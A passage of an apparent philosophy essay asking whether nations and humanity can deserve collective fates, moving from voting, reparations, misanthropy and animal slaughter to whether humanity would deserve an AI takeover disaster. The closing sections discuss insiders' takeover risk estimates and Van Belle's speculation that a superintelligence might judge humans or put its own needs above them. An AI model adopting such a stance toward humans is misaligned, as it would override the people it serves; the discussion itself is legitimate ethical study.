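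Finally, suppose that everyone who voted is still alive and that a third of them voted for factories. Miller thinks people who lose a fair vote must normally share the burdens of the result. He makes an exception for decisions so offensive, or so far outside the group's authority, that they justify civil disobedience.

Steinhoff replies that voting for a crime makes someone liable for it and voting against it does not. He also thinks the exception has strange results, because a person who opposed and disobeyed both a ban on jaywalking and a policy of genocide would have to share the costs of the ban but not those of the genocide. Miller could say that a fair vote creates obligations only within certain limits, but the victims of the worst decisions would still have fewer people to claim compensation from.

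The minority in the pastoral country has a weaker complaint than Steinhoff's dissenters, because nobody is asking it to pay for harm to others. It has only missed out on a higher income, and if the vote had gone the other way, the majority would have lost the way of life it preferred. The complaint would be stronger if the minority were a region that loses every vote, since its people would hardly have a fair chance to influence decisions.

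### The luck of being born somewhere

In 1981 the American philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished two kinds of luck. Option luck is how a deliberate gamble turns out, when someone could have foreseen the risk and declined it, such as buying shares that then lose their value. Brute luck is the result of risks that nobody chose to take, such as being hit by a meteorite. Insurance connects the two, because someone who could have insured a house against fire and decided not to has taken a gamble.

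Many philosophers who care about equality think people should generally bear their own option luck, but that others should help with bad brute luck. By this standard, the same low income in the pastoral country can call for different treatment within one family. It is option luck for a grandmother who voted for the quiet life, but brute luck for her newborn grandchild, because no one can choose a country of birth or insure against it in advance.

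The child's position looks like option luck only if the whole nation counts as a single chooser. Tan objects that Rawls treats nations this way but not people within a country. If nobody deserves the talents they are born with, as Rawls held, then in Tan's view a child born into a country with poor economic policies does not deserve that fate either. Rawls could answer that *The Law of Peoples* is about the justice of societies, not the well-being of individuals. That explains why he treats nations as the choosers, but it doesn't make the child responsible for the country's policies.

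A nation's results may also depend on other countries. Rawls thinks that political culture matters most to a country's wealth, and notes that Japan has done well with few natural resources while Argentina has had serious difficulties with many. The philosopher Thomas Pogge calls this kind of view "explanatory nationalism". He objects that it ignores the effects of trade practices, international law and what people in rich countries consume. For example, if a government encourages farmers to grow sugar and a large importer then imposes a tariff, the farmers' losses are only partly the result of their own country's gamble.

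People disagree about how much the child can claim. Miller thinks other countries must protect the child's basic human rights, while Tan wants global institutions to distribute wealth more equally. Akhtar asks why someone who accepts Miller's argument from basic needs should stop at basic rights. Even on Miller's view, outsiders must not let a child starve because the child's grandparents voted for bad policies.

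### Inherited debts and reparations

Children inherit the results of what their nation did to others as well as what it did to itself. Miller agrees that people today are not to blame for what their ancestors did, but he argues that they can be responsible for failing to put it right.

Miller imagines that his grandfather stole a valuable painting from someone else's grandfather, and that it still hangs in his hall. If he knows it was stolen and keeps it, he is continuing an injustice. The same can be true of a group. In another example, farmers from one village raided a neighbouring village and stole a machine. The present villagers took no part in the raid, but they still use the machine. Miller thinks they should return it and probably pay some compensation for its loss.

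Most claims for reparations are harder because there is no painting or machine to return. In these cases, Miller appeals to inheritance more generally. People born in a rich country benefit from its roads, laws and institutions, and they claim these benefits as members of the nation. He argues that they should therefore accept the burdens that came with those benefits, including responsibility for damage to outsiders.

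The political theorist Simon Caney points out that many of the individuals and companies that produced past greenhouse gas emissions no longer exist, which makes it difficult to say who should answer for them. Miller replies that a nation can connect generations in a way these emitters cannot. A state is less suitable, because its borders and regime may change. For example, it isn't obvious that today's German state should answer for pollution from East German factories.

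People can't refuse a national inheritance as easily as a personal one, however, so there should be a limit on the debts that come with it. The law usually sets such a limit for individuals. If a woman dies leaving £50,000 and debts of £80,000, her creditors can take the £50,000, but her son does not owe them the remaining £30,000. Similarly, it would be unfair to make a generation pay so much for its ancestors' wrongs that it was worse off than if it had inherited nothing.

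There must also be a wrong or a harm to put right. Miller does not think past emissions give rich countries a large debt of this kind. He suggests that people could not reasonably have known the danger before about 1985. Such ignorance removes blame but not necessarily liability, as in the case of the polluted river. He also argues that if emissions had stopped then, those already released would have warmed the planet by no more than about 1°C, and that the greatest danger comes from adding later emissions to them. He would instead have countries that are not poor share the cost of cutting emissions through equal sacrifice.

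In his comment on Miller's lecture, Joseph Chan gave an analogy that favours historical responsibility. Two groups use a fallen tree as a bridge over a ravine. One has used it for years to trade, while the other has crossed only occasionally to get medical help. When the second group starts to trade as well, the tree becomes too weak to use. Chan thought the first group should pay most of the cost of a new bridge.

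Miller replied that this assumes every crossing weakened the tree. If the tree would have lasted indefinitely under the original pattern of use, he thought the groups could share the cost according to how much each expected to benefit in future. Climate scientists have since found that warming is roughly proportional to the total carbon dioxide emitted, which supports Chan's comparison. Miller could still say that the damage grows faster than the temperature.

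A debt can also be invalid from the beginning. In 1825 France sent warships to Haiti, a former French colony where enslaved people had won their freedom, and forced it to agree to pay 150 million francs to compensate the former colonists. Haiti borrowed to pay, and its people were still repaying the loans in 1947. They inherited a debt that their ancestors should never have owed. If France should now return the money, it is because the money was never France's to keep, as with the stolen machine. French taxpayers would bear the cost even if they were guilty of nothing and did not deserve to be poorer.

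## Whether humanity as a whole can deserve its fate

Unlike a nation, humanity has no government that can vote for a policy, borrow money or apologise. People still judge it as a whole, and some conclude that it deserves to suffer or die out. The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer inferred humanity's guilt from the misery of human life. Modern misanthropes judge humanity by what humans have done, especially to other animals. If either is right, the first two premises of the argument from desert may be true.

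### Schopenhauer's eternal justice

Schopenhauer set out his view in the first volume of *The World as Will and Representation*, published at the end of 1818. He was answering the old complaint that cruel people often live well and die peacefully, while their victims die in misery with nobody to avenge them. Courts punish some wrongdoers, but slowly, and many escape. Schopenhauer thought that another kind of justice, which he called eternal justice, never fails, because the offence and the punishment are the same event.

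Schopenhauer's argument depends on his metaphysics. He held that the world people perceive, with its separate things in space and time, is only an appearance, and that every person and animal is a manifestation of a single blind striving, the will to live. When a robber stabs a traveller, they appear to be separate people, but the same will is acting in one and suffering in the other. On this view, the robber shares in the pain and the traveller shares in the guilt, though both believe otherwise.

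Schopenhauer concluded that we can learn what human beings are worth morally by looking at their fate as a whole, which is want, misery and death. He argued that their fate would not be so sad if they were not, as a whole, worthless. He added that if someone could weigh all the world's misery against all its guilt, the two would balance.

The sociologist Georg Simmel objected that adding up guilt and suffering ignores the fact that one person may commit the crime and another may suffer for it. Woods (2014), in *Schopenhauer's Pessimism*, replies that eternal justice was never meant to be fair to individuals, because treating individuals fairly is the job of courts. Woods imagines a cruel emperor whose laws outlive him by many generations and send a subject to a slow death for a minor offence. On Schopenhauer's view, eternal justice is still done, because the will both inflicts the harm and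 suffers it.

This is a fair reading of Schopenhauer, but the argument from desert needs a reason why particular people should bear a harm, and this reading doesn't provide one. The Schopenhauer scholar John Atwell also pointed out that if a single being does everything to itself, there is no wrong to punish. He compared this to a man whose hand pinches his foot.

Even someone who accepts Schopenhauer's metaphysics should not conclude that humanity deserves further harm, because if guilt and misery already balance, nothing more is due. The theory doesn't single out humans either, since a rabbit caught by a fox is as much the will as any person is. Schopenhauer also thought that people who fully understood eternal justice would lose the wish to repay evil with evil.

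Without the metaphysics, Schopenhauer is only inferring guilt from misery. Job's friends do the same in the Bible. After Job loses his children and his health, they tell him that he must have sinned, and God rebukes them. Suffering is evidence of guilt only if something reliably makes the guilty suffer, which Schopenhauer needed to prove. In 1800 more than two in five children died before age five, and now fewer than one in twenty do. If humanity's fate showed its moral worth, this improvement would mean that people had become morally better, but it came from things like vaccines and clean water.

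### A verdict on human character

In Kidd and Morgan's interview *Why misanthropy?*, the philosopher Ian James Kidd defines misanthropy as a moral condemnation of humankind as it has come to be. Most people use the word to mean hatred of people, but someone can make this judgement without hating anyone, and can still love their friends.

A list of crimes is not enough to condemn humanity as a whole. A critic could say that people behave badly mainly in extreme situations such as war, or that a few monsters do most of the harm. In *Philosophical Misanthropy*, Kidd (2020) explains that the misanthrope must therefore show that human failings are entrenched, obvious and found nearly everywhere. These include everyday failings, such as small lies and indifference to the suffering of strangers.

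David E. Cooper, who had defended collective blame in 1968, made a case of this kind fifty years later in his book *Animals and Misanthropy*. According to Kidd's review, *Animals, Misanthropy, and Humanity*, Cooper argues that the way humans treat animals reveals hatred, greed, vanity, mindlessness and bad faith. Few people work in slaughterhouses, but Cooper would see wilful ignorance and hypocrisy in someone who buys cheap chicken and pretends it is "ethical meat". He adds that animals have virtues, as when a Labrador rests its head on the knee of its sad owner, and that vices are not typical of them.

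The comparison with animals is unfair to humans. Cooper says cats toy with mice because their owners confuse them, praising them for a dead rat and slapping them for a dead robin. If upbringing excuses the cat, it should excuse much of what people do too. And if animals can't be cruel because they don't understand what they are doing, it is hard to see how they can earn full credit for kindness.

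Cooper's criticism of humans could be right without the comparison. But he aims it mainly at cultures and ways of life, which can be bad but cannot deserve anything. People could abolish factory farming, for example, but they could not punish it for the harm it caused.

Misanthropes also disagree about how to respond to their own verdict. Kidd describes four stances. Immanuel Kant identified and rejected two of them: the Enemy of Mankind, who hates people and may turn to violence, and the Fugitive, who runs away from them. Kidd adds the Activist, such as Confucius, who tries to reform people, and the Quietist, such as the Daoist thinker Zhuangzi, who lives modestly and stays out of trouble. Cooper is a quietist and recommends gardening and watching birds.

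None of this is an argument for punishing humanity. If Feinberg was right that people primarily deserve attitudes, humanity may deserve nothing beyond a misanthrope's condemnation.

### The harm to animals

A stronger argument starts from the amount of harm humans do. The South African philosopher David Benatar is best known for arguing that coming into existence always harms the person who is born. In *The Misanthropic Argument for Anti-natalism*, Benatar (2015) argues separately from the harm that person will do to others. He claims that people have a duty not to create new members of a species that causes vast amounts of pain and death, and that humans are such a species. The duty is presumptive, meaning a good enough reason could override it, but Benatar thinks this happens very rarely, if ever.

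To support the first premise, Benatar asks readers to imagine people breeding an animal as destructive as humans are. Nearly everyone would condemn the breeders. The example is persuasive about breeding, but it says nothing about what the animals deserve. To reach a conclusion about desert, the argument would have to go something like this:

1. Animals can suffer, and their suffering matters morally.
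2. Humans make enormous numbers of animals suffer and die, mostly for food that many people could do without.
3. Humans know this, or could easily find out, and could stop.
4. Those who knowingly do great harm without a good reason deserve harm themselves.

The second step is the easiest to support. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2025) uses United Nations data to put the number of land animals slaughtered in 2023 at 85.4 billion. Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* notes that such counts leave out the male chicks that the egg industry kills.

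Fish are harder to count because governments record them by weight. Sentient Media gives a range of 211 million to 339 million farmed fish a day. *How many animals are farmed and slaughtered each year* cites a 2024 estimate by Mood and Brooke for wild fish.

| Animals killed | Number per year |
|---|---|
| Land animals slaughtered for meat | 85 billion |
| Farmed fish | 77 to 124 billion |
| Wild-caught fish | 1.1 to 2.2 trillion |
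| Total | About 1.3 to 2.4 trillion |

That is 150 to 300 animals a year for each person alive. Even the lower total is more than ten times the number of humans who have ever lived, which anthropologists estimate at 117 billion.

However, the number of deaths does not measure suffering. Most of the animals in the table are wild fish, which would have died anyway, perhaps eaten by a predator. Chickens are a clearer case, since people kill about 75 billion of them a year and Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory farmed* concludes that most farm animals probably live on factory farms. Someone who thinks a chicken's suffering matters even slightly should find this alarming.

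The third step is much weaker as a claim about everybody. Benatar estimates that an average meat eater consumes at least 1,690 animals in a lifetime, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But in a survey the Pew Research Center published in 2021, 39% of Indian adults said they were vegetarian. A herder in a dry region may have little else to eat, and toddlers don't choose their food. The argument could show that many adults deserve blame, but this would be summed desert, and it would vary greatly from person to person.

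### Harmful, better gone or deserving to end

People who are angry about what humans do to animals may say that humanity is harmful, that the world would be better without it, or that it deserves to die out. These are different claims. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so it might be good to wipe out the mosquitoes that spread it, but no mosquito deserves to die. Conversely, a surgeon who murders a rival may deserve prison even if the town would be worse off without its only surgeon.

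The American philosopher Todd May (2018) argues in *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?* that human extinction might be both a tragedy and a good thing. It would be a tragedy because art, science and a certain kind of wonder would disappear, but it might be good because humans destroy ecosystems and make animals suffer on factory farms. May treats whether humans deserve to die out as a separate question, which he calls important but expressly sets aside.

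To weigh these, May asks how many human lives it would be worth sacrificing to save the works of Shakespeare. He thinks even one innocent life would be too many. He reasons that if art is worth so little compared with lives, it cannot make up for the suffering and death of so many animals, unless animals matter far less than people do.

May's comparison omits the happiness of the people who would otherwise have lived, which is a major loss. He also assumes that the harm will continue. Current Affairs' *Against Human Extinction* (2018) asked in reply why people shouldn't just stop destroying the world instead. The number of land animals slaughtered grew by 1.79% in 2023, about twice as fast as the human population, which supports May's assumption, although the trend could change.

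In an interview recorded in December 2025 and published by Qureshi and Wiblin, the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen gave the example of slavery, which was once common but was prohibited relatively quickly by nearly every society. As a reason for pessimism, he cited factory farming, which philosophers such as Peter Singer have criticised for decades but which continues because people have grown used to cheap meat.

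Mogensen also pointed out that if many wild animals have lives full of hunger, disease and fear, it may not be bad for there to be fewer of them. Even if their lives are slightly good, people may disagree about how to add them up. Suppose a valley could support either 10 people with a welfare of 90 each or 1,000 wild animals with a welfare of 1 each. The people's total is 900 and the animals' is 1,000, so someone who cares only about total welfare should choose the animals. Someone who thinks no number of barely good lives can outweigh a few excellent ones could choose the people.

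The philosopher Émile Torres has classified views on whether human extinction would be bad. Torres first separates going extinct, which is the process, from being extinct, which is the state that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it caused suffering or cut lives short. They disagree about the rest:

- Equivalence views hold that nothing else about extinction is bad. If everyone freely decided not to have children, there would be nothing bad about humanity dying out.
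- Further-loss views hold that the state of being extinct is also bad, because of what it rules out, such as future happy lives or a complete science of the universe.
- Pro-extinctionist views hold that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist.

Benatar is a pro-extinctionist, and May leans that way but accepts that extinction would bring further losses. The table shows where each of the three claims about humanity fits.

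| Claim | What it needs | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity is on balance harmful | Its harms exceed its benefits | Compatible with all three views |
| Its end would be good | The harms will continue, and ending them matters more than what would be lost | Pro-extinctionist |
| It deserves to end | Humanity is responsible for a wrong, and extinction is a fitting penalty | None of the three |

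Torres's classification does not include the last claim because its categories concern what is good or bad, while desert depends on what someone has done. A person could consistently think that humanity deserves to end and that its end would be a terrible loss.

Most pro-extinctionists would not want extinction as a punishment. Benatar and the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement accept humanity dying out because people stop having children, but they reject killing everyone. The Gaia Liberation Front, a fringe group that called for killing everyone, is a rare exception. Dying out peacefully would hardly be a penalty, since the people who chose it would live full lives and nobody would be born to suffer the loss. Killing everyone would be severe enough to count as a penalty, but nearly all pro-extinctionists consider it wrong.

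How humanity ended would also affect animals. Mogensen thinks an AI disaster that killed all humans would probably be bad for the rest of life on Earth too, although factory farming would presumably stop. So someone who cares about animals can't assume that human extinction would be good for animals.

The New Atlantis' *Humanity Does Not Strike Back* reviews a book by the critic Adam Kirsch about writers who welcome human extinction. The review raises a different objection, that people who adopted extinction as a goal would have less reason to look after what the living depend on. This is plausible as a reason not to aim at extinction, but it doesn't suggest that humanity is innocent.

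### Who decides for humanity

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, a body of governments, voted to stop commercial whaling. Norway objected and later resumed commercial whaling, as did Japan after leaving the commission in 2019. Each of these states can be held responsible for its decision, but humanity as a whole made no decision about whaling because it has no procedure for making one.

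The United Nations does not give humanity such a procedure, because the General Assembly mostly makes recommendations and its members are states, some of which do not let their own people vote. Humanity is therefore an aggregate by both French's test and List and Pettit's, much more like the set of people born in May than like a company. If only group agents can have corporate desert, humanity has none.

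Even the best counterexample, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, does not show that humanity has acted as one or could do so again. The treaty phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations has joined it. But about 190 governments each decided to join, and no shared body decided for them. Even a future world government would be responsible for its own decisions and not for everything humans had done before.

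People often blame humanity and understand one another when they do, but this does not show that humanity can deserve blame, since people also blame the weather. The claim that humanity has ruined the oceans is usually about fishing fleets, governments, shipping companies and customers. Naming them makes the accusation more exact and makes it possible to act on it.

### Children, victims and people not yet born

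If humanity is not an agent, what it deserves can only be the sum of what its members deserve, and its members differ greatly. *'Humanity'*, a paper on what human extinction would mean, starts from the dictionary definition of humanity as all living human beings. By United Nations estimates, about a quarter of them, or two billion people, are under 15, and the babies among them have done nothing that could make them deserve harm.

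Humanity also includes the victims of the crimes people hold against it. Benatar's evidence includes the genocide in Rwanda and the rising seas that threaten Tuvalu. If all of humanity deserved punishment for these, the survivors of the genocide would deserve to suffer again because of it, and the people of Tuvalu would deserve punishment for emissions that came almost entirely from other countries.

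Many of the worst offenders are already dead. Benatar reports that Genghis Khan was responsible for killing 11.1% of the people on Earth. That is a reason to condemn him, but nothing that happens to people now can give him what he deserves.

People who are not yet born raise a further problem. If humanity came to a violent end in 2100, the victims under 70 would all be people who don't exist today. They can't deserve it yet, because they haven't done anything. They might do wrong later, but condemning them in advance would be pre-punishment. People who are never born can't deserve anything, so preventing their births can't be a punishment for them.

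Even if most people alive are guilty, perhaps of harming animals, it doesn't follow that humanity deserves death or something close to it. In the group of 100 people, punishing everyone equally brought the group closer to what it deserved if more than half were guilty, but that calculation assumed that the guilty all deserved the same sentence and that everyone received it. A shopper who buys factory-farmed eggs because everyone else does may deserve criticism, but not to be killed. The two billion children in the group further weaken the case for punishing everyone, since, as Hurka points out, punishing the innocent is worse than sparing the guilty.

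### Credit for what people have done well

If people can hold humanity's crimes against it, they should also count what it has done well. In 1980 the World Health Organization declared that vaccination had ended smallpox, which had killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century alone. People abolished legal slavery almost everywhere. They also wrote the books and music that May would miss.

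Benatar anticipates this reply. According to the encyclopedia, he argues that most people could never have produced humanity's great achievements, so nobody should judge the species by its exceptional members. That seems fair, but it would also rule out judging the species by Genghis Khan and Stalin, since most people could not have done what they did either. Benatar can still point to common failings, such as conformity and careless cruelty, but the other side can then point to common virtues, such as looking after sick relatives and helping strangers who are lost.

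Benatar also thinks it would take saving many more than two lives to make up for one violent murder. He may be right about how to weigh goods and harms, but what someone deserves for good acts doesn't cancel what they deserve for bad ones. A nurse who has saved a hundred patients and then murders one deserves both gratitude and prison. Similarly, ending smallpox doesn't excuse factory farming, and the people who ended it deserve no less credit because factory farming exists.

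The philosopher Toby Ord suggests in *The Precipice* (2020) that people can assess civilisation as a whole for virtues such as patience and prudence. He thinks humanity's neglect of risks to its own survival shows a lack of them. Assessing humanity this way helps people see what they need to do better, and it allows for praise as well as blame. But speaking of humanity as if it were one person does not make it an agent, so this way of speaking gives no more support to the claim that humanity deserves a good future than to the claim that it deserves a bad one.

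Credit is as hard to spread across a group as guilt is. Someone born in 2010 did nothing to end smallpox, just as Lewis's unmusical man gained no merit from his gifted brother. If humanity cannot deserve extinction because most people are innocent of its crimes, then the brilliance or bravery of a few people cannot make it deserve a wonderful future.

In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard argue that causing human extinction would wrong earlier people who gave up their lives, limbs or livelihoods for posterity, even if everyone alive agreed to it. Someone who died fighting slavery, for instance, did so partly for people not yet born, and extinction would make that sacrifice less worthwhile. If they are right, there is a reason to keep humanity going that does not depend on anyone alive today having earned it.

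People can deserve good things they haven't earned. A sick child deserves care without having achieved anything, and the world's two billion children have the same kind of claim to a decent future.

### Humanity as a bystander

The best reply to these objections is that humanity, like Held's bystanders, is to blame for never having organised itself. On this view, the lack of a decision procedure is no excuse, because it is part of what people have done wrong.

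The reply has some force. Billions of people can now talk to one another, and information about factory farms and the climate is easy to find. The Montreal Protocol is evidence that states can cooperate on a global problem. Someone who knows all this and still says "nobody is in charge" sounds like one of Held's pedestrians making excuses for letting the man in the collapsed building bleed to death.

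But three people on a pavement can agree on a plan in a minute, while eight billion people speak thousands of languages, and many of them live under governments that would imprison them for trying to organise. If Igneski is right that people share such a duty only when they know, or should know, that they can prevent the harm together, humanity as a whole has probably never met that condition. The most powerful governments and companies come much closer, and they are already group agents.

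On Held's view, if an unorganised group is to blame, so is each of its members. Babies are part of humanity and can't be to blame, so the blame must fall only on those who could have helped and did not. A farmer who campaigned for years to change the law on cages has done what this argument requires, even if the campaign failed.

Sauchelli (2025), in *Axiological pessimism, procreation and collective responsibility*, notes that earlier arguments of this kind, including Benatar's, do not draw on the current philosophical literature on collective responsibility. Sauchelli argues that if human existence is bad overall because of the terrible evils it involves, people share a responsibility to end procreation by morally permissible means. This responsibility concerns what people should do in future, and its purpose is to prevent suffering, not to give anyone what they deserve.

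The penalty would also have to fit the fault. Held's pedestrians deserve blame for failing to help, and perhaps they should pay for the man's funeral, but they do not deserve to have a building fall on them. Similarly, adults who could have worked together to end factory farming and did nothing may deserve blame, and may owe it to the animals still alive to start now.

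## Whether humanity would deserve a disaster caused by its own AI

In November 2026 the American AI researcher Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) quotes him explaining that AI systems would pursue their own goals, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

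If an AI that humans built caused a disaster, someone might say that humanity deserved it because humans built the AI knowing it was dangerous. Someone might also say that humans treat weaker animals badly, so they could not complain if a stronger being did the same to them.

### Building AI while knowing the danger

The first argument has four premises:

1. Humanity built advanced AI.
2. Humanity knew that it might cause a disaster.
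3. Humanity could have stopped and did not.
4. Those who knowingly take an avoidable risk deserve the harm if it comes.

The second premise is clearly true of some developers. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. With about eight billion people alive, that amounts to between 800 million and two billion expected deaths.

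Christiano, also an insider, helped invent a widely used method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and he recently joined OpenAI's board. He told the Toronto audience that if development continued as fast as possible, a takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip". He put the risk for the following year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

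These numbers are personal judgements, and other experts would give very different ones. But a developer who believes even the lowest of them and carries on is knowingly taking a terrible risk.

It is harder to say what the public knew. In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, the philosopher LaBossiere (2026) suspects that companies' warnings are partly a sales technique, since an AI powerful enough to kill everyone could surely also replace many workers. He adds that frightening the government into regulating AI could help large companies keep out new competitors. He still worries that the danger is real. But someone who hears a company call its own product deadly while continuing to sell it has some reason not to take the warning literally.

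### Who decided and who objected

Humanity built advanced AI only in the sense that humanity landed on the Moon. A few companies did the work, with investors' money and their governments' permission.

Many people objected, including some of those developing AI. In July 2026, demonstrators held a "Stop the AI Race" march in San Francisco, which appears in Huo's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Later that month, senior staff at the biggest AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to slow development so safety measures could catch up, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). In September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) quotes his warning that the leading companies were "gambling with our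 lives".

A few days later the companies themselves seemed to agree. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on one Saturday. Other tech executives disagreed. According to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that each company should make sure its own technology was safe, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that market forces were enough and no new laws were needed.

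Later that month the AP-NORC Center, a polling organisation, asked 2,140 American adults about the speed of AI development. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too quickly (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans), and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

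The poll is good evidence that most Americans did not endorse what the companies were doing, but it is less useful as a measure of consent. Nobody asked the participants whether they would accept a 10% chance of extinction in return for better medicine, and even the 27% who thought the pace was about right might have refused. American adults are also only about 3% of the world's population, and they cannot consent to a risk on behalf of people in Kenya or Peru.

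### Customers, voters and bystanders

Perhaps people who objected to the gamble still took part in it by using AI products, voting for governments that allowed it, or failing to organise against it.

Customers help pay for AI. Someone who spends $20 a month on a chatbot gives its maker $240 a year, which is one part in 100 million if the company takes in $24 billion a year. A tiny share is not in itself an excuse, any more than it was for the people pushing Zimmerman's boulder. But those people knew they were pushing it at a car, whereas a student who uses a chatbot to check her French homework may have no idea that her subscription pays for research into more dangerous systems.

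The student benefits from the chatbot, but unlike the employees of Miller's polluting firm, she has no vote in the company. A better candidate is an investor who reads Anthropic's warning about existential risk and buys the company's shares hoping to profit, because that investor knowingly helps to fund the gamble.

Voting is an even weaker link. President Trump opposed slowing AI down, so an American who voted for him gave that policy some support. But people vote for a candidate's whole programme, and this voter may have cared mainly about taxes or immigration. An American who wanted slower development had no obvious party to vote for, since 39% of adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle AI well. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained to Ortutay and Sanders that under the president's approach "we're just going to allow these companies to do whatever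 they want". It would be odd to say she took part in the gamble just because the companies are based in her country.

Failing to organise can be a fault, as it was for Held's bystanders. The marchers in San Francisco passed McGary's test by publicly dissociating themselves from what the companies were doing. Someone who thought AI was reckless but never told their representative may deserve some criticism, though not much, because one more letter would probably have changed nothing.

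### Whether humanity could have stopped

The third premise is more convincing for AI than it would be for most of humanity's failures. Ending factory farming would require billions of people to change what they eat. But only a few companies can build the most advanced AI, and four of them publicly agreed in less than a day that they should slow down.

LaBossiere compares an AI company to a neighbour whose project might blow up the neighbourhood. If the neighbour says that someone else will build it anyway, he is saying that somebody must be allowed to risk killing everyone. LaBossiere rejects this because humans could stop everyone from building it. They have made agreements about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, even if they "cheat a bit".

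Amodei was less hopeful in a January 2026 essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), where he argued that AI is such a "glittering prize" that human civilisation will find it very difficult to restrain it at all. His view has some merit, since a company that stops alone may lose its customers to a more careless rival and leave the world no safer. But this excuses each company only when considered separately, because all of them together could have stopped. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that in theory the leading AI startups could slow down at any time. Competition, the hope of profit and a White House that did not want to fall behind China stood in the way.

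Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They say a group lacks control if it cannot "come together" to choose goals. By this definition, humanity was not in control of AI development, because it had no way to choose a goal for that development. Someone who agrees with Held could answer that humanity should have found a way to choose one.

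Even so, the best evidence that someone could have stopped AI is also evidence of who could have stopped it. If a handful of companies and two or three governments could have done so, they are the ones who failed, and the easier it would have been for them, the less sense it makes to blame a farmer in Bangladesh.

### Bringing it on oneself

Suppose humanity really had chosen the gamble, perhaps in a worldwide vote in which every adult voted yes. People could then say that humanity had brought the disaster on itself, but it would not follow that humanity deserved it.

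A mountaineer who knows that one in ten climbers dies on a certain peak, and climbs it anyway, is responsible for the risk. If she falls, she cannot demand compensation. Miller calls this outcome responsibility, and Dworkin calls it option luck. But few people would say that she deserved to break her neck, and a rescue team would still search for her.

The gamble with AI is also more like driving a bus than climbing a mountain, because it puts other people at risk. Suppose a bus driver races a train to a level crossing and loses, killing forty passengers. The driver deserves a penalty for recklessness, but the passengers' deaths are the harm that made the decision so wrong, not the penalty for it. An AI disaster would likewise not be a just punishment for building AI recklessly, because most of those who died would be victims of the recklessness.

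Someone who imposes a risk on others should at least be able to compensate them if it goes wrong, as drivers can because they carry insurance. AI companies could not pay for the damage from such a disaster. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and compensation would be impossible if the disaster killed everyone.

People who knowingly took the risk might deserve very different things, even though an AI that killed them all would give them the same fate. A chief executive who believed there was a 10% chance of killing everyone, and who continued mainly to beat a competitor, might deserve severe punishment even if nothing went wrong, just as a drunk driver who gets home safely still deserves blame for the trip. An engineer who joined the same company to work on safety, and who signed the letter asking for a slowdown,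 might deserve very little blame or even some credit.

### Treating humans as humans treat animals

The second argument is that, given how humans treat animals weaker and less intelligent than themselves, they could not complain if a more intelligent AI treated them the same way. This argument does not depend on who built the AI.

Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, asks how a conscious artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more intelligent than humans, might judge them. He proposes eight principles that such an AI might hold. The first is "recurprocity", a word he coined from "recursive" and "reciprocity" for the idea that a being can hope for roughly the same treatment from its superiors as it gives to its inferiors. An ASI might one day face a more powerful successor, so it has a reason to treat humans well.

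| Principle | Van Belle's confidence | What it could mean for humans |
|---|---|---|
| Recurprocity | High | ASI treats humans as it hopes its own successor will treat it |
| Increasing morality | Low | ASI is more compassionate and fairer than humans are |
| Finer moral distinctions | High | ASI judges individuals separately from humanity |
| Greater variance | High | Some ASIs are much better than humans, and others much worse |
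| Insurance | High | ASI protects humans because it may not be able to replace what they have |
| Precaution | High | ASI protects any being that might be able to suffer |
| Care for family | Low | ASI favours humans because they made it |
| Gradualism | High | ASI puts its own needs above those of humans |

Van Belle says that he has no empirical evidence for these principles and that his confidence levels are subjective. The principles are possibilities, and some of them conflict. For example, precaution would protect humans, while gradualism could leave them with very little.

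Recurprocity supports the argument less than it first seems to. It is a prediction about what a prudent AI would do, so it cannot show what humans deserve. It also gives an ASI a reason to be kind, since an ASI that treated humans as badly as humans treat chickens would have to fear the same from its own successor. That reason disappears if the ASI can prevent anyone from building a successor, or expects the successor not to care what it did.

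Van Belle also drafts a scorecard that an ASI might use to judge how well humanity helped to bring ASI about, rather than how humanity treated animals. Humanity gets its highest mark for the money it has invested and good marks for building data centres and networks and for putting AI to beneficial uses. It gets poor marks for the quality of its training data, the aims of its AI systems and its lack of philosophical reflection. Because the judge here is an ASI, the spending that looks reckless in the first argument counts in humanity's favour.

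Van Belle adds that a fuller assessment would include how humans treat one another, other species and the environment. But he thinks that most people act fairly well most of the time, and that news and social media do not reflect this. An AI that learned about humans mainly from the internet would therefore judge them on a biased sample.

### The appeal to consistency

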